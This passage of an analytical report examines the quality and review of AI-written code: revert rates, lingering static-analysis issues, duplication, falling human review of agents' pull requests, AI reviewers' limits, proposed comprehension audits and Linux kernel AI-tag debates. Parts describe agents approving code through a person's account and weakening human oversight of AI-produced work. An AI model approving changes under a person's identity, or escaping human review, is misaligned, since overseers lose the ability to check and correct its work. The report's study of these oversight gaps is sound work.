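The human revert rate ranged from 0.90% to 1.6% across the three groups of projects, so how Claude Code compares with people depends on which group's human rate is used. Claude Code had a lower revert rate than people in the projects that used it, but a higher one than people in the projects that used Aider.

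These rates don't show that Claude Code and Aider make fewer mistakes. Developers usually repair the faulty part of a change in a new commit and keep the rest, and they can discard a bad commit before sharing it. Neither leaves a revert in the public history. The AI commits' recent dates and the gaps in the archive may also make the tools look better than they are, as with their bug-fix ratios. The evidence is still enough to rule out that developers undo a large share of these tools' commits.

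### Problems that remain in the code

Churn and the revert rate don't measure flaws that nobody fixes. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) looked for such flaws in 302,579 commits by Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. The commits came from 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from users). The study covered Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code, excluding tests and documentation.

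The researchers ran static analysis on each file before and after each AI commit. They counted a warning as introduced by the commit if it appeared only afterwards, on a line the commit had changed. They then checked whether the warning remained in the latest version of the project.

The study found 484,366 issues introduced by the commits. About 89% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain. Another 6% were correctness problems, and about 5% were security problems. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issue, but those that did averaged 17 or 18 each. The share of commits that introduced an issue ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, although the tools may have been used for different kinds of work.

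The AI commits also fixed 439,817 existing code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced. But they introduced more correctness problems than they fixed, and about 1.5 security problems for every one they fixed.

Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 105,364 (22.7%) remained in the latest version:

| Age of issue | Still present |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
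| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

The similar rates suggest that most of the issues that disappear do so within weeks, and that the rest can stay for a long time. If developers removed issues at a steady pace, a smaller share of the oldest ones should remain. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, Devin introduced a call to an undefined variable that developers took 42 days to fix, so a two-week measure of churn would have missed the fix.

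The 22.7% probably understates how many issues remain in merged code. It implies that more than three quarters of the issues had gone, which is surprising because Rahman and colleagues found that developers had changed only 28% of agents' merged lines by the end of 2025. Developers may be more likely to change lines with warnings. But Liu and colleagues searched every branch for AI commits, so an issue on a branch that nobody merged could count as gone. They also count an issue as resolved if someone deletes the whole file. Their accuracy figures imply that about 48 of the 99 issues they checked by hand were still present, although that sample may have come from relatively few commits.

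Liu and colleagues did not compare AI commits with human ones because they could not be sure that unmarked commits contained no AI-written code. The study therefore shows that problems from AI commits accumulate, but not whether they accumulate faster than problems from human commits.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 that did not. It dated adoption from the first commit of a Cursor configuration file and chose comparison projects with the same main language and a similar history of activity.

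The study used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same months. For example, if warnings rose from 100 to 150 in projects that adopted Cursor and from 100 to 115 in the others, the estimated effect would be 150 ÷ 115 ≈ 1.30, or a 30% increase. The study also adjusted for project size, age and activity.

Adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Static-analysis warnings rose by 30% on average and code complexity by 42%, and both stayed higher for the rest of the six months shown. The complexity score measures how hard code is to follow. For example, it rises when a program nests one condition inside another.

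In a second model that better accounted for how codebase size and the pace of work affect each other, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. The extra warnings therefore seem to come mainly from more code, which fits the finding by Mao and colleagues that AI-written code has no more alerts per line. The extra complexity is harder to explain by the amount of code alone.

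He and colleagues suspect that some developers gave up on Cursor after setting it up, which would help explain why the gain in speed was brief. Warnings and complexity increased more in projects that showed signs of sustained use. The data end in August 2025. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the estimates compare Cursor with ordinary practice at the time rather than with coding without AI.

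Google's DORA research programme surveys software teams about delivery stability, or how often releases fail or need urgent repairs. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that DORA's 2024 study linked each 25% increase in AI use to 7.2% more instability. It says DORA's 2025 research and a 2026 analysis also linked AI use to instability, but gives no figures for either. Instability is closer to what users experience than churn is, but these surveys can't show whether AI-written code caused the failures or whether, for instance, teams using AI released larger changes.

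### GitClear's rising duplication

GitClear first reported rising churn in 2024, after analysing 153 million changed lines of code. Its latest study, with the software company GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive, said that churn had increased "only somewhat". According to LeadDev, the study found that duplication had risen by 81% since before AI tools were common. It also found that developers moved existing code to new places 70% less often, which suggests they were reusing less of it, and that changes to code more than a year old fell by 74%.

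GitClear's reports differ on how much duplication has risen. An earlier LeadDev article describes an eightfold increase in duplicated blocks during 2024 alone. That is a rise of 700%, so the 81% must come from a different measure unless duplication later fell sharply.

GitClear's comparison of developers also doesn't establish that heavy AI users rewrite a larger share of their code. Its *AI Research Background* says that heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users, and 9 times as much churn. If a non-user writes 900 lines that last and 100 that don't, their churn rate is 10%. A heavy user would then have 900 churned lines and 3,600 to 9,000 durable ones, for a churn rate between 9% and 20%. GitClear itself says that the difference in output partly reflects who uses AI most.

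Mao and colleagues found that 14.29% of lines were duplicated in AI-written code, compared with 27.57% in matched human-written code. Nearly all of the gap came from text repeated across files. They often used two human samples for each AI sample and looked for them in the same folder first, which gave the human samples more chances to match each other. Human-written code still had more duplication across files when they kept only one human sample per AI sample. But if their tool searched only the sampled files for copies, it would have missed AI-written code that repeated code elsewhere in the project.

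A trend over time and a matched comparison can disagree because they include different projects. Suppose developers write 1,000 lines in established projects in 2022, and 28% are duplicated. In 2026, AI writes 1,000 lines in those projects, 14% of them duplicated, and 1,000 lines in new projects, 60% of them duplicated. Overall duplication rises from 28% to 37% (740 of 2,000 lines), even though AI halved it in the established projects. A matched comparison like the one by Mao and colleagues would leave out the new projects. GitClear's trend can also rise because people change how they write their own code.

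The measures may also miss different things. Harding describes codebases with five "similar yet different" implementations of the same function, and a tool that looks for repeated text could miss most of them.

The Cursor study avoids part of the problem by comparing trends in similar projects. He and colleagues estimated that adopting Cursor raised the duplicated share of a codebase by 7%, with a 95% interval from a 2% fall to a 17% rise. This is weak evidence that Cursor increased duplication at all, and an 81% rise is far outside the range. However, they measured the whole codebase, where years of older code can dilute a much larger change in newly added code.

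## How much AI-written code does anyone review before release?

Review can stop a fault before the code is merged, whereas rewriting, reverts and leftover warnings all concern code that a project has already accepted. Published figures for how much AI-written code is reviewed range from 16% to 100%. "Reviewed" can mean that someone other than the author approved the change, that the reviewer was a person, that the review was thorough, or that the reviewer understood the code.

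Suppose the online shop merges 100 pull requests from coding agents in a month. Its rules require approval from a second account, so all 100 were approved. A review agent approved 70 and people approved 30. The people read every changed line in 10 pull requests and skimmed the other 20. For two of the 100 pull requests, somebody at the shop could explain without help how the code works and how it might fail. The shop's review rate is 100%, 30%, 10% or 2%, depending on what counts as review. Someone who looks only at the approval records will see 100%.

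### A startup where every merge had an approval

*Who Approved This?* describes a fintech startup that merged 263 pull requests into its main version between 3 and 16 October 2026, not counting automatic dependency updates. Every one had an approval from an account other than the author's, but for 71 (27%) the only valid approval came from an AI agent using the technical lead's account. Sometimes the agent was passing on the lead's decision and sometimes the lead had left the decision to the agent, but nobody recorded which approvals were which.

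The startup's two engineers approved the other 192 from their own accounts. One of them also used agents to read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews, then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to approve. When asked whether they had read and understood every changed line, the engineers rated their agreement at 3 and 4 out of 5, but nobody tested their understanding.

Approval records can also fail to show careful review. One engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

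The approval rule still had an effect. Before the startup began working under it in late September, 264 of 391 merges (68%) had no prior approval from a second account. Afterward, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1 hour to 21.7 hours, although the startup changed its testing and merging routines in the same weeks.

AI can now approve code changes without using a person's account. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the number of approvals a project requires. The feature is in preview and off by default. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a similar check, in which a policy file sets how many people must approve changes to each part of the code and where Claude may approve.

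### Agents' and people's pull requests compared

AIDev, the dataset of 932,791 agent pull requests, has detailed review records for only 33,596 of them, from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars. In this subset too, Codex wrote most of the pull requests (65%), while Claude Code wrote 1.4%, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026).

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. Only AI tools had reviewed another 23%, and people had taken some part in reviewing the remaining 16%. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans'. The figures imply that people took part in reviewing only about 10% of agents' pull requests in the other projects. Whether a person reviews a pull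 request therefore seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent wrote the code.

These rates could be too low or too high. Duma and colleagues treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone read it and approved it silently. But they count any human comment as participation, including "thanks" or an instruction to an agent to fix a failing test. Such instructions made up 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests and 2% of those on people's.

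Estimates of how many agent pull requests humans review depend on which comments a study counts. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed agent pull requests, 61% of them merged, from AIDev projects with at least 500 stars. It classes 9,799 as human-reviewed because they had a human comment. Duma and colleagues found human participation in only 5,350 of the full 33,596, so the two studies must have counted different kinds of comment.

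Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, cite earlier work on AIDev showing that projects accept agents' pull requests significantly less often than people's. They also found that accounts were more likely to merge their own pull requests when an agent had written the code. The account often belongs to the developer who launched the agent, but AIDev doesn't separate these cases from agents acting on their own, according to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026).

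*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked another set of public projects into 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to the share for human-written pull requests, about 14%. Agents' pull requests were also merged several times faster than people's.

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests | Source |
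|---|---|---|---|
| A person took part in the review (same projects) | 30.1% | 30.8% | Duma and colleagues |
| Only people reviewed it, among those reviewed (same projects) | 8.1% | 25.2% | Duma and colleagues |
| The submitter merged it, among those merged | 77.5% | 57.6% | Yoshioka and colleagues |
| Only the author, or the developer who launched the agent, examined it | 40.1% | 21.5% | Agarwal and colleagues |
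| No human review, among those merged by early 2026 | Close to 14% | About 14% | Agarwal and colleagues |

The main dispute is whether a developer who launches an agent, reads its pull request and merges it counts as the code's reviewer or as its author, in which case nobody has independently reviewed it. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice alone determines whether agents' pull requests get more or less independent review than people's. A fast merge doesn't necessarily mean the code went unread, because the developer may have read it in the agent's window before opening the pull request.

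Agents rarely appear as the approver in public records. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found an automated account as the approver for 54 merged agent pull requests, or 0.24%. In 33 of those, a person had already finished a review and the bot only carried out the merge. But an agent working through a person's account, as at the fintech startup, would be counted as a person.

### How closely people look

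*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined merged pull requests in 2,135 public repositories, mostly from prominent AI developers. Someone other than the submitter had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but the gap disappeared when all contributors were weighted equally. These projects therefore have far more human review than those in AIDev. The exception was 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, for which the review rate was below 30%.

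However, by June 2026, people wrote 36% as many review comments per line on AI-involved pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on the rest. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output grew to 2.8 times its earlier level. If reviewers had written as many comments as before, the rate per line would have fallen to about 35% (1 ÷ 2.83). So reviewers may be commenting about as much as they used to, on nearly three times as much code. Some may also be leaving routine points to AI reviewers.

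*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Pull requests also waited 3.5 times as long for a review. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, and approvals of human pull requests in the same projects fell, so neither easier changes nor a general trend explains the result. The study attributes the change to habit and growing workload. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks agents do well, in which case some of the scrutiny they dropped was unnecessary.

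This is consistent with the finding by Agarwal and colleagues that fewer agent pull requests go without human review, because a project can review more of its pull requests while spending less effort on each.

### Eight times the code, the same number of hours

Suppose an engineer spends five hours a week reviewing 1,000 changed lines, or 18 seconds per line. If the engineer's colleagues start merging eight times as much code, as Anthropic's typical engineer did between 2024 and spring 2026, the same five hours leave 2.25 seconds per line. Reading at the old pace would take 40 hours a week. In general,

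time per line read = review hours ÷ (lines merged × share of lines that people read)

If a team produces eight times as many lines of code, and its reviewers work the same hours at the same pace, they can read only one line in eight. Automated checks then have to cover the other 87.5%.

Anthropic (2026) says it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 in September. Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, writes that an internal version of Claude Tag merges more than half of the company's code, with engineers "owning final approval", but an engineer can approve code without having read it.

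On Anthropic's Claude Code team, every pull request goes through automated tests, a group of agents that look for bugs, and a separate security review (Wang 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). A classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people, though some parts of the code always need human approval. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author. When the author is the only human involved, the only other reviewers are AI.

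From June to September 2026, the team more than doubled its merges while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that less human reading did not cause many more obvious failures, but weaker evidence about subtle ones. If merges exactly doubled and the revert rate fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts still rose by 20%. The revert rate also leaves out faulty features that the team switched off instead of reverting.

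### How good are AI reviewers?

AI already does much of the code review. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by He and others as finding that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopt coding agents. The companies that make coding agents also sell tools to review the code. According to *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026), Anthropic launched a beta of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub, in November 2026.

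Anthropic tested its AI reviewer on old code changes and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. These bugs had already got past the company's engineers and existing checks, so the reviewer might well catch a larger share of ordinary bugs. But the test can't show that the AI could replace human reviewers, because it left out the bugs that people had caught.

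An AI reviewer that stops a third of such bugs also can't offset eight times as much code. If the number of bugs per line reaching this last check stays the same, 5.3 times as many bugs would still get through (8 × ⅔). The reviewer would have to stop 87.5% of them to hold the number steady. A catch rate also has to be reported with a false-alarm rate, because a tool that flagged every line would catch every bug.

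Academic tests of automated review tools are less favourable. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), every tool scored substantially below human reviewers, often despite writing more comments. The tools rarely raised problems of design, documentation or maintainability, which often depend on knowing a project's conventions. The benchmark dates from March 2026, so it doesn't cover the newest models.

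*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) studied 13 AI reviewers in AIDev and found that 12 had an average "signal ratio" below 60%, meaning that more than 40% of their feedback was of little use. Pull requests reviewed only by AI tools were merged 45% of the time, against 68% for those reviewed only by people. The merge rates are weak evidence about the quality of AI review, because people may ignore pull requests they don't want, leaving a bot as the only reviewer.

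AI review is also less valuable if a model overlooks the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Suppose the model that wrote the code and the model that reviews it would each catch 60% of the bugs. Together they would catch 84% if their misses are independent, but still only 60% if they miss the same bugs.

paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer's blog post, offers some relevant evidence. In 51 cases, the developer had a second model review a change that Claude had already passed, and in 29 (57%) it found a serious bug. This suggests that a second model is worth having, but a second review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs. To test for a shared blind spot, researchers would have to plant matching faults in Claude's code and in other authors' code, then compare how often Claude finds each.

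*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace people as the required approvers of most changes. A merge would depend on test coverage, security scans and a record of the agent's reasoning, and a person would sign off only where someone has to be legally accountable. The argument is stronger than the benchmark results suggest, because the realistic alternative is often a person who spends two seconds on each line, and even a mediocre AI reviewer might find more bugs than that person.

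Besides finding bugs, Wang lists spreading knowledge of the code through the team as a purpose of review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase. Few people understood all of a large program before AI, either, but when an engineer wrote a change and a colleague read it, at least two people usually knew how that part worked.

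### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues worry that AI companies are automating their own research faster than staff can follow it, and they propose testing staff's understanding directly. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which using AI to learn a new programming library impaired developers' understanding, code reading and debugging.

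In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of work, such as a new training dataset or a change to how a company trains its models, which may span hundreds of commits. They study it before telling the people responsible that it was chosen, then call them to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice. If agents had rewritten the filter for a company's training data, the auditors might ask how it works, why the team chose its threshold and what happens when it fails. Staff may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to produce answers.

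For each important aspect of the work, at least one person must be able to answer the auditors' questions, but no one has to know everything. The auditors look for evidence that someone on the team had this understanding when the team approved the work. They expect deep knowledge of the design, the code and the process that produced them, and familiarity with the results. They don't expect anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers often can't.

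The team can pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team shows that it has fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything. The proposal protects individuals from punishment and lets teams appeal.

A company can't examine everything, so the auditors would take samples. If a share *p* of the work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

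1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. A small sample can therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but passing it isn't strong reassurance, because a company where 16% of the work would fail has about a 5% chance of passing all 17 audits.

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried the method and that its grading rules are immature. Few independent auditors have the necessary expertise, and those who depend on an AI company for access or income may hesitate to fail it. The notice is short to limit how much staff can cram before the meeting.

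The more basic disagreement is about whether people need to understand code that passes every automated check. Bodkin and colleagues argue that companies should keep human oversight until someone makes a strong safety case for removing it, because no one has shown that AI review is adequate by itself. Passing an audit wouldn't prove that the code is sound either, since people can explain a design clearly and still miss a bug in it. The audit would be useful in practice when something breaks and someone has to fix it quickly.

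Bodkin and colleagues designed the proposal for the research divisions of leading AI companies. They leave its use in ordinary software to future research, and say that audits of such software would probably require less detailed expertise.

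## Which indicators would track the risk?

More faults can reach users even while each line of code gets better, if the amount of code grows faster than people and tools can check it. A simple formula separates the causes:

serious flaws released = thousands of lines written × serious flaws per thousand lines × share not caught before release

Suppose a group of companies writes 10 million lines of code in a year, with 0.5 serious flaws per thousand lines, and its checks catch 60% of them. Of the 5,000 flaws, 2,000 reach users. A few years later, the same companies use AI to write 30 million lines in a year. The code has only 0.4 serious flaws per thousand lines, but the reviewers are overstretched and the checks catch only 50%. Of the 12,000 flaws, 6,000 reach users, which is three times as many as before even though the code has 20% fewer flaws per line.

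In this example, the share of flaws that the checks miss rises from 40% to 50%, a factor of 1.25. That cancels the improvement in the code (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), so the number of released flaws triples along with the volume of code. To keep that number at 2,000, the companies would have to catch 83% of the flaws.

The 0.5 is close to the rate of high-risk alerts that Mao and colleagues found in both AI-written and human-written code. But an alert may be false, a scanner misses many flaws, and developers had already checked that code before committing it. The formula needs the density before any checks, which is harder to measure. *Between the Commits* (2026) points out that existing measurements of how often AI-written code is wrong can't detect errors fixed before the commit.

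### From flaws to harm

The harm a released flaw does depends on its exposure, meaning how many systems run the code and who can reach them. An SQL injection flaw in the online shop's in-house search endangers one database, and only employees can exploit it. The same flaw in a library used by 5,000 public websites would let anyone attack 5,000 databases.

Harm also depends on how long the flaw stays open. If flaws arrive and disappear at a steady rate,

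open flaws at any time = flaws released per year × average years until repair

If 2,000 new flaws appear each year and repair takes six months on average, 1,000 are open at any time. If new flaws tripled to 6,000 a year but the average repair time fell to two months, 1,000 would still be open. Faster repair could therefore offset the whole increase, and AI can help with repairs too.

Average repair times can hide the cases that matter most. In early 2026 an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Greig (2026) reports in The Record that one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups within seven. Cutting the average repair time from six months to two would not have helped a customer attacked on day four.

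### Five criteria

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that counting bugs and reviewing code are becoming obsolete as ways to evaluate security, and that useful metrics are missing. This seems too pessimistic about counting, because a count of flaws is still informative if people know how much code it covers and keep looking for flaws in the same way.

A good indicator should measure what it claims to measure and have a known denominator, since 50 flaws may be many or few depending on how much code was checked. It should give two firms with the same risk about the same score, and managers shouldn't be able to improve that score without reducing the risk. It should also be cheap enough for an ordinary firm to report several times a year. The ratings below are judgements of how well nine candidate indicators meet these criteria.

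| Indicator | Measures risk | Known denominator | Comparable across firms | Hard to game | Affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI share of merged changes | No | Yes | Only with one definition | No | Yes |
| Models' pass rate in security tests | Partly | Yes | No, it rates models | Partly | Yes |
| High-risk alert density at release | Partly | Yes | Only with one scanner | Partly | Yes |
| Human review coverage | Partly | Yes | Only with one definition | No | Yes |
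| CVEs per unit of released code | Partly | Rarely | No | No | Partly |
| Exploited vulnerabilities | Yes | Partly | No, most firms have none | Mostly | Yes |
| Time to fix | Yes | If it includes open cases | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| 90-day churn | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Revert and change-failure rates | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |

### Indicators available before release

The AI share of merged changes doesn't appear in the formula. If a company's AI share doubles while its volume, flaw density and catch rate stay the same, it releases as many flaws as before. The company can also change its reported share by choosing another unit or switching off commit markers. The share can be badly wrong even without any intent to mislead. *Between the Commits* describes 205 projects from SWE-chat, a dataset of developers' sessions with coding agents. The typical project had eight logged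 sessions, yet 57% of the projects had no AI-authored commits. A policymaker who looked only at commits could conclude that most of these projects don't use AI.

Security tests of models, such as Veracode's, can give an early warning because researchers can run them on the day a model comes out. But the pass rate doesn't show what any particular firm releases, and a model's maker could raise it by training on similar tasks, unless the testers keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly. Averages across models are easy to misread because they give a rarely used model the same weight as a popular one. If one model writes 90% of the code and fails 20% of the tasks, and another writes 10% and fails 60%, the plain average failure rate is 40%, but the average weighted by use is 24%.

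Alert density at release is closer to the real product, but it depends on which alerts are counted. About half of the alerts that Mao and colleagues found concerned unused or ineffective code, so a company could greatly reduce its count by automatically deleting unused variables, with little effect on security. Counting only high-risk alerts avoids this problem. Regulators would also have to keep the scanner's version and settings constant, since a new set of rules can raise the density even if the code has not changed.

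The line count in the denominator is also easy to inflate. AI can produce thousands of harmless lines in minutes, and each one lowers the density. Comments can lower it too if they are counted, and Mao and colleagues found more of them in AI-written files. For example, a program with one alert and 1,000 lines of working code has a density of 0.91 alerts per thousand lines if it also has 100 lines of comments, and 0.71 if it has 400.

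Flaw density has to be reported with the total number of flaws, because even an accurate density can mislead on its own. In the opening example, the released code has 2,000 flaws in 10 million lines in the earlier year and 6,000 in 30 million lines in the later one. The density at release is 0.2 per KLOC in both years, although the number of flaws tripled.

Measuring human review coverage requires a rule for who counts as the code's author. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) treats the person directing an agent as the author, however much of the code the agent wrote. It cites NQA-1, a quality standard for nuclear facilities, which requires someone other than the originator to verify the work. Under this rule, approval by the developer who launched the agent wouldn't count as review. That would make coverage more comparable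 across firms, but a second person could still approve all the code without reading it.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly advises teams to measure how reviewers behave and what they repair, not merely how many changes are labeled as AI-written. One way to measure review is to plant known flaws. If a company hides 50 realistic flaws in changes awaiting review and its checks stop 30, its estimated catch rate is 60%. The margin of error is 14 percentage points, so a small firm could detect only large changes in the rate. The method also takes staff time, and someone has to remove any uncaught flaws before they reach users. The company could game it by planting easy flaws or warning the reviewers, which is a reason to have outsiders choose the flaws. Still, it would directly estimate the catch rate, which none of the nine candidate indicators does.

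### Indicators available after release

An easier way to estimate the catch rate is to compare the number of flaws a company caught before release with the number found later. If it caught 60 and users reported 20, it seems to have caught 75%. But the estimate falls as later discovery improves. If an AI scanner then finds another 40 flaws that were already in the release, the estimate drops to 50% (60 of 120), even though the original checks stopped the same 60 flaws.

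CVEs per unit of released code suffer from the same problem. According to Greig, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) counted more than 67,000 new CVEs in 2026 by late September. But submissions to the US National Vulnerability Database had already risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and AI wrote little code for much of that period. Google's researchers found that many of the 2026 disclosures came from a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink. A vendor that searches its products thoroughly and publishes what it finds can look worse than one that doesn't search. Rewarding low counts would encourage vendors to fix flaws without disclosing them. The rate is also hard to calculate because few companies publish how much code they release.

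Exploited vulnerabilities are much closer to harm than those that have only been discovered. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports findings by the security company VulnCheck that attackers exploit few of the vulnerabilities AI discovers. A vendor can't easily hide an attack that outside investigators have documented. But the numbers are too small to compare most firms, and they depend on what attackers choose to do. Vulnerabilities also account for only part of the harm from attacks. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as cited by Veracode, found that attackers got in through vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches.

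A national total can be more informative when it separates exploited vulnerabilities by severity and timing. Markovic reports, citing Google's figures, that the number of exploited vulnerabilities rated high-risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly rate quadrupled, compared with a rise of two thirds for all exploited vulnerabilities.

Attackers exploit a zero-day before the vendor knows about it and an n-day after the vendor has disclosed and patched it, so the two call for different remedies. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. Subtracting them from the totals leaves two or three n-days a month in 2025 and six or seven in 2026. Most of the growth therefore came from flaws that users could in principle have patched.

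"Time to fix" should be reported as two numbers, the time from report to patch and the time from patch to installation. Vendors control the first, but customers often control the second. For n-days, installation time matters more, and a vendor's excellent patching record would not reveal slow installation.

Companies can shorten their reported repair times by starting the clock late, rating a flaw as less serious, publishing a patch that only partly works, or leaving out difficult cases. If a company fixes nine serious flaws in five days each and leaves a tenth open for a year, the average repair time for fixed flaws is five days. The share of serious flaws still open 30 days after being reported would include the tenth flaw and be 10%.

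Churn is a poor measure of risk, since most rewriting doesn't fix defects. A manager could also lower 90-day churn by postponing repairs until day 91, which would increase the risk. The 90-day window does include later repairs, though, and Mao and colleagues advise developers to plan testing and review beyond the first days after a commit.

The revert rate misses bad changes that developers repair or switch off instead. The change-failure rate is the share of deployments that cause a failure needing urgent repair. It includes those cases and covers outages, which vulnerability counts leave out. But it depends on the size of each deployment. If a team has five failures in 100 deployments, its rate is 5%. If it splits the same work into 500 deployments and has six failures, its rate drops to 1.2%, even though users experience more failures. Small deployments are often a good idea, but a regulator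 should ask for the number of failures as well as the rate.

### Should policy track AI authorship at all?

All the indicators of harm apply to human-written code too. An attacker can exploit a flaw whether a person or a model wrote it, so a government could set the same standards for all released software. The opposing view is that nobody can find the causes of AI-related faults, or warn others about them, without knowing which code a model wrote.

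Linux kernel developers have debated on their mailing list a rule that contributors must add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and model they used. Dan Williams argued that kernel developers have long debugged tool problems without recording tool versions in the project's history. Rostedt (2025) replied that if several developers use the same agent and a pattern of bugs appears only in their code, the agent is probably the cause, and others can check everything else it wrote. Rostedt said the aim was to find a faulty tool, not to shift blame from the developer.

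Khosravani and Mockus support a standard marker for AI use in commits because companies that use open-source code otherwise can't reliably tell where that code came from. Hanqing Zhao of the Vibe Security Radar wants the flaws in AI-written code counted, and told Infosecurity Magazine that everyone calls AI code insecure "but nobody is actually tracking it".

By July 2026, several kernel developers were fed up with the tags. Pinchart (2026) quotes a patch in which Jeff Layton proposed abolishing them because many people ignored the rule, the tags gave AI companies free advertising, and nobody had a clear purpose for the data. Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled that the tags were meant to help identify code from a model after a copyright ruling against it, or from a model prone to a particular kind of security flaw. But Corbet couldn't say whether the tags would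 ever prove useful for either purpose, and found them on only 706 commits, about 5% of the total, in a test version of the kernel.

Kicinski (2026), who automatically strips the tags from networking patches, raised the more serious statistical objection that inexperienced developers who trust a model's output tend not to label their work, even though their work most needs a label. Torvalds (2026), the kernel's creator, had made much the same point in January, writing that the documentation "is for good actors".

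The bias could be large. Suppose careful developers submit 500 AI-written patches, 2% of them faulty, and tag 80% of the patches as AI-written. Careless developers submit another 500, 10% of them faulty, and tag only 10%. If tagging is unrelated to faults within each group, 13 of the 450 tagged patches are faulty, a rate of 2.9%. The true rate for all 1,000 is 6%. The other 47 faulty patches would count as human-written, making people's code look worse than it is.

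This objection rules out comparing fault rates through voluntary tags, but it weakens Rostedt's argument much less. If eight of the 13 tagged faults involve the same mistake by the same model, developers can search all their code, tagged or not, for that mistake without needing a complete count.

The tags can also help reviewers. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), another senior kernel developer, reviews work differently when he knows the contributor used AI, so he opposed Layton's patch. Carvalho Chehab (2026) replied to the same proposal that only the quality of the patch matters, and that bad AI-written patches are usually easy to recognise anyway. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a laboratory study that casts some doubt on how easily people recognise them. The study's 28 developers were unreliable at recognising AI-written code, but they checked it more and repaired it better when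 told that a model had written it. However, the study used short fragments, whereas Carvalho Chehab sees whole patches with telltale descriptions. Tags may also lose their effect once they appear on most changes, because reviewers cannot give every change extra attention.

Low compliance isn't necessarily permanent. Stoakes (2026) cited Corbet's experience that contributors often don't know the rule and add the tag when asked. Stoakes also argued that a rule helps maintainers enforce good practice even if many people break it.

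The kernel developers compromised by replacing the model's name with "LLM". Christian Brauner wrote the patch, Corbet circulated it for comment in July 2026, and the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* page now uses that wording. The page also requires the person submitting the code to review it and take full responsibility for it. The change keeps the signal that Kroah-Hartman wanted but removes the model's name, which Rostedt's argument depends on.

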